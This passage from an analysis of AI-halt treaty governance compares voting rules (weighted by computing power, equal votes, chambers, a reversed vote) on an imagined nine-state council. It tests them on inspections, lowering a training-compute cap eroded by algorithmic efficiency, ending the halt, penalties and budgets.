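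A second experiment asked people to choose between designs, which is closer to the choice negotiators would face. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) describes a survey in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents compared imaginary versions of the UN. According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, these differed in how votes were distributed, whether some members had vetoes, what majority was needed and how the UN enforced its decisions.

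Many respondents wanted the UN to keep or increase its authority over governments, and wanted bodies that represent citizens directly to have more control. This is encouraging for an institution that halts AI development, which would need more authority over its members than most organisations have. But people's preferences also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. People may sincerely disagree about which rule is fair, as when an Indian prefers votes by population and a Spaniard prefers one vote per state.

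The 2016 survey comes closest to showing whether people in non-leading states care most about votes, fairness or results. In its experiments, results and good procedure both mattered, and an equal say mattered least. However, its main figures combine three non-leading countries with the United States, so they cannot show whether Filipinos or South Africans think differently from Americans. Neither survey concerned AI, and respondents did not have to weigh a share of the votes against protection from a catastrophe.

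Governments appear to care about votes and seats much more than their citizens do. African states campaigned for years for guaranteed places on the IAEA Board, and China held up the test ban treaty over four votes on its council. Diplomats know that a seat brings information and bargaining power, which few members of the public have any reason to think about. A halt treaty would need support from both groups, since governments would negotiate it and voters could later elect leaders who promised to withdraw. Researchers could learn more by asking people in countries such as Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands to choose between versions of a full agreement, some giving their country more votes and others offering more open inspections, more access to permitted AI or more say in when the halt ends.

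## The designs compared on one imagined halt council

The effect of a voting rule is hard to see in real institutions because they differ in so many other ways, but an invented example can hold everything else fixed. Suppose nine states run a halt. The two leading states, A and B, have 50% and 20% of the members' combined AI computing power. Three supply-chain states have 6% each, and four small states (small in AI, whatever their population) have 3% each.

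These shares are less lopsided than the real ones, which would let A win most weighted votes alone.

### Who can pass and who can block

Four of the designs need some detail before they can be compared:

- The board has seven seats. A, B and the three supply-chain states hold designated seats, and two of the small states hold elected ones. It decides by simple majority.
- The double majority requires two thirds of all votes, including a majority of the five advanced states (A, B and the supply-chain states) and a majority of the four small ones.
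- The chambers are A and B, the three supply-chain states, and the four small states. In one version a decision needs two thirds of all votes and no chamber may oppose it by majority. In the other, a majority of every chamber must approve.
- Under the reversed vote, an action goes ahead unless three quarters of the members, or seven of nine, vote to stop it.

Nine states can form 512 coalitions, counting the empty one. The last column of the table shows how many of them could pass a decision if every state voted for or against.

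| Rule | Smallest group that can pass a decision | Smallest groups that can block it | Coalitions that can pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-leader council | A and B | A; B | 128 |
| Computing power, over 50% | A and any other state | A | 255 |
| Computing power, 70% | A and B | A; B with two supply-chain states | 158 |
| Computing power, 85% | A, B, two supply-chain states and one small state | A; B; the three supply-chain states | 76 |
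| Equal votes, majority | Any 5 | Any 5 | 256 |
| Equal votes, two thirds | Any 6 | Any 4 | 130 |
| Consensus | All 9 | Any 1 | 1 |
| Board with designated seats | Any 4 of its 7 members | Any 4 of its 7 members | 256 |
| Double majority | 3 advanced and 3 small states | 2 small states; 3 advanced states | 80 |
| Chambers, none opposed | 6 states, if no chamber is opposed | A and B; 2 supply-chain states | 96 |
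| Chambers, all approve | A, B, 2 supply-chain and 3 small states | A; B; 2 supply-chain states; 2 small states | 20 |
| Reversed vote | Any 3 | Any 7 | 466 |

When votes follow computing power and a decision needs more than 50%, A holds exactly half the votes and can win with any one partner. The eight other states can form 255 non-empty coalitions. Each wins if A joins and loses otherwise, so A is decisive 255 times. Any other state is decisive only when it is A's sole partner, which happens once. B therefore has one of the 263 swings (cases in which a state is decisive), the same as a state with 3% of the computing power.

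| Votes needed | A's share of power | B | Each supply-chain state | Each small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 97.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 44.4% | 27.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 85% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 9.4% | 4.3% |

At 70%, power on the Banzhaf index happens to follow computing power fairly closely. At 85%, B is as powerful as A with less than half the votes, because no decision can pass unless both agree. B would have good reason to insist on 85%. If A wanted to inspect a site in B and every other state agreed, they would have 80% of the votes, which is enough at the two lower thresholds but not at 85%. B could not get an inspection of A at any threshold, even with the support of all seven non-leading states.

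The 85% threshold also affects the non-leading states differently. The supply-chain states together hold 18%, which is enough to block a decision, but the four small states together hold only 12%.

Equal votes remove that difference, perhaps too thoroughly, since a supply-chain state has no more say than any other state even though the halt depends on its exports. The board restores some of the supply-chain states' influence, because all three always sit on it and need only one more vote to win, while two of the small states are always waiting for a seat.

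The double majority requires the votes of at least three advanced and three small states. That already makes six, so the two-thirds requirement adds nothing here. Two of the four small states can block any decision, because a majority of the four is three. Neither leading state can block a decision alone.

As with the seabed-style chambers described earlier, each leader has a veto if the chamber that A and B share must approve a decision by majority, but not if the chamber can block a decision only when a majority opposes it. The drafters would also need to specify whether a majority means a majority of those voting or of all the chamber's members. If only those voting count, A can still block a decision when B abstains, because A's vote against would be the only one cast. Counting all members avoids this.

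### An inspection in A

Suppose a small state accuses A of training a forbidden model. Five states vote for an inspection: B, one supply-chain state and three small states, including the accuser. A votes against. The other two supply-chain states, which rely on A for their defence, abstain, and so does the last small state.

Five members vote for the inspection and one votes against, but the supporters hold only 35% of the computing power, so it fails at every weighted threshold. It also fails in the two-leader council, under consensus, and where every chamber must approve. It passes under the other rules if abstentions do not count. If the two-thirds rule counted all nine members, it would fall one vote short.

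A failed vote lets the training run continue, and the result may be permanent. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once it exists, other states cannot realistically verify that its owner has deleted every copy. An unnecessary inspection takes some of the host's time and may expose some secrets, but a missed one may be impossible to correct.

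Delay also becomes more dangerous as the halt goes on. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that secretly resumes development needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years, because both sides have kept adding chips. Cooperation breaks down in month 18.9, when that catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, because monitoring strong enough to deter a breach would then cost more than a country gains from cooperating. After its 2005 finding on Iran, the IAEA Board took over four months to report the country to the Security Council. The same delay would use up a third of the catch-up time at the start of a pause and more than two thirds of it two years later.

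A reversed vote prevents this kind of deadlock, but the chemical weapons rule works poorly with only nine states. The accuser and the accused may not vote, so stopping an inspection would take all seven of the others. B could harass A with repeated requests as long as one friendly state declined to vote. A threshold of two thirds, or six votes, would work better for a council this small.

Scher and colleagues' draft limits harassment by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. It also requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, but a state that rejected every name could still delay a visit the council had ordered.

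### A limit that loosens by itself

A training cap limits the number of arithmetic operations, but the members fear capability, and better algorithms and data keep making models more capable for the same number of operations. If the council cannot agree to lower the cap, the halt weakens every year.

The newest estimate of how fast this happens comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, who pooled four earlier measurements. Efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year in his central estimate, which means that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5. Over three years the factors multiply:

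2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 16

Under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could then train a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the halt began. To keep the halt equally strict, the council would have to lower the cap to about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Tadepalli's plausible range is 1.5 to 7.5 times a year, and half the weight in his average goes to the cost of running models rather than training them. For training, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year, but some estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and Barnett cites estimates of up to 60 times.

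| Estimate | Improvement per year | After three years | Cap as strict as 10²⁴ FLOP was at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 16× | 6 × 10²² |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 8× to 216× | 1.3 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²¹ |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1,000× | 10²¹ |
| Barnett, highest figure | 60× | 216,000× | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

By Epoch AI's figure, the cap would have to fall to a tenth of the level at which MIRI's draft starts monitoring training. The draft also leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, partly because such a cluster would need two years to reach the cap. After three years, the same cluster could match the original cap in about 46 days at Tadepalli's rate, or in less than 18 hours at Epoch AI's.

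These sums may overstate the erosion, because past gains came while training runs were growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains have been much larger in big training runs than in small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, far below any proposed cap, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if computing power keeps growing, and capabilities eventually stagnate once it stops. The lowest of Tadepalli's four inputs, which counts only the gains that do not depend on scale, implies just a 1.3-fold improvement in three years.

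There are also reasons to doubt that a cap would slow progress this much. Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to better training data, and notes that models recently improved without much more computing power for training. Developers who could not build larger models would also work harder to improve small ones. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

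Banning some research would slow the erosion, and Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would need such a ban. He thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Lowering the cap late can limit the next training run, but it cannot recall the models that developers trained while the council debated.

Governments can deadlock over a limit even after they have agreed on it. In 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization agreed on a carbon-pricing system for ships, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its formal launch later that year. In December 2026 members approved a text that weakens the measures (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). They then put off adopting the system again, although most countries backed its core design (World Resources Institute, *Another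 Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). Talks will continue in 2027, and until then shipowners pay no global carbon price.

A and B could each block a lower cap under any rule that gives them a veto. The small states might object too, because their university laboratories and start-ups train modest models that a cap of 6 × 10²² FLOP would newly forbid. Two small states would be enough to block the cap under the double majority.

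The automatic yearly cuts suggested earlier would make deadlock favor the halt, but somebody would have to choose the rate. If the treaty assumed that training became 2.5 times more efficient each year and the true figure was 10, the cap would still become 64 times more permissive in three years. MIRI's draft allows its technical body to test models trained under the cap, which would give a better basis for the cuts. If this year's models did better than last year's with the same computing power, the staff could estimate how much more permissive the cap had become and lower it by that amount. A leading state would find it harder to call such a cut exploitation, since the cut would only restore the limit the state accepted when it joined.

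### Ending the halt

If the council deadlocks over ending the halt, the limits stay in place, so a demanding voting rule is much safer for this decision. Scher and colleagues defend their consensus rule by arguing that it makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the limits. But their draft also requires consensus for a lasting cut in the cap, where deadlock would let the limits keep eroding.

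All this assumes that the treaty has no end date, as in MIRI's draft. Plan A schedules a restart five years after the pause begins. If a treaty adopted such a date, the halt would expire if the council deadlocked, so the clause on duration could remove most of the protection that the voting rule provides.

A rule can also be too demanding. Under consensus, one state with 3% of the computing power could keep the other eight waiting for decades, or sell them its consent. If every chamber must approve, either leader could do the same, and A might be happy to do so if it already had the best permitted systems. A leader with no chance of winning the vote might leave instead. Scher and colleagues concede that governments may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of dissolving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

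If nobody can end the halt but the same council cannot lower the cap, the limit still loosens by some factor every year, so part of what the members refused to permit by vote happens anyway.

### Penalties, rules and money

If the council cannot agree on a penalty, the violator keeps what it gained and other states learn that cheating goes unpunished. But Barnett classes weak enforcement as reversible, unlike the creation of a dangerous model. A council can therefore deliberate somewhat more over a penalty than over an inspection, provided the forbidden work has stopped in the meantime.

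A penalty can also pass without being carried out. Suppose A and the four small states vote to cut off B's supply of chips, while B and the three supply-chain states vote against. With equal votes, the embargo passes by five to four. But the three supply-chain states are the ones that would have to stop the deliveries, and since they opposed the embargo, they might well keep delivering. If the rules required that no chamber be opposed, supporters would first have to win over at least two of the three. However, suppliers allied with A could use the same rule to shield A.

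The treaty could reduce this problem by treating penalties differently according to their severity. The measures in MIRI's draft include extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and a call for sanctions. If a breach was found, extra monitoring could start automatically unless the members voted to stop it. Sanctions that other states had to carry out would need those states' support.

Deadlock over the budget weakens the halt as soon as the inspectors' pay runs out. Under every weighted rule, A could block a budget that the other eight members supported. It may be simpler to change the default than the votes, so that last year's budget continues until the members agree on a new one. Amendments are less urgent, and a strict rule for them protects small states from losing their votes. But the definitions need an easier procedure. Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement would need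 updating if developers found a way to build powerful AI with far fewer chips.

### Five votes under twelve rules

The next table applies every rule to one vote of each kind. Abstentions do not count.

- Inspect A: B, one supply-chain state and three small states are in favour, A is against, and the others abstain.
- Lower the cap: all seven non-leading states are in favour, and both leaders are against.
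- End the halt: A, B, two supply-chain states and one small state are in favour, and the other four are against.
- Cut off B's chips: A and the four small states are in favour, and the others are against.
- Adopt the budget: everyone except A is in favour.

| Rule | Inspect A | Lower the cap | End the halt | Cut off B's chips | Adopt the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-leader council | No | No | Yes | No | No |
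| Computing power, over 50% | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power, 70% | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power, 85% | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Equal votes, majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal votes, two thirds | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Consensus | No | No | No | No | No |
| Board with designated seats | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Double majority | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
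| Chambers, none opposed | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chambers, all approve | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reversed vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The halt stays strong if the third answer, on ending the halt early, is no and the other four are yes. No row in the table has all five of these answers. Consensus prevents an early end to the halt but also blocks the other four decisions, while the reversed vote allows all five. A treaty would produce all five answers if it used a reversed vote for the other four decisions and required every chamber to approve an end to the halt.

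Different invented votes would change some entries. The table also cannot show whether A and B would obey a lower cap they had both opposed, or would join a body that could impose one.

### The case against several rules

Using different rules for different decisions makes a treaty harder to understand, and a state that expects to lose under one rule will argue that another applies. This has happened in the UN Security Council, where permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a proposal to treat a question about Czechoslovakia as procedural, and then vetoed the measure itself.

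A halt would offer many such openings. MIRI's draft counts training operations either as they are or as their 16-bit equivalents, whichever number is higher. If the council decided to count only the 16-bit equivalents, a developer training in an 8-bit format could do roughly twice as much under the same cap. A might present this as a technical correction, while the small states would call it a loosening that every chamber had to approve. If the same voting rule applied to every decision, nobody would gain by arguing about how to classify this one.

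The main reply is that states already accept voting rules this complex. The IMF uses three voting thresholds. Forethought notes that organisations often have different rules for different bodies and issues. The Council of the European Union decides many questions by qualified majority but taxes and security by unanimity, and ITER, an international fusion project, uses weighted votes but requires unanimity for its budget, new members and amendments.

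A halt treaty could also sort proposals by their effect instead of their subject. A proposal would count as loosening if it allowed any training run that the current rules forbid, which would settle the case of the 8-bit format. The head of the technical staff could classify each proposal within a day, and the ruling would stand unless two thirds of the members overturned it. This would prevent any single state from vetoing the choice of rule the way the Soviet Union did.

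Mixed proposals would remain difficult. If A offered to accept a lower cap in return for an exemption for medical models, the council could vote on the two halves separately, but then A might lose the exemption and still face the lower cap. A could insist that neither half take effect without the other. The whole bargain would then depend on meeting the stricter voting rule, as happened when the IMF's members made their 2010 quota increase conditional on an amendment that the United States could veto.
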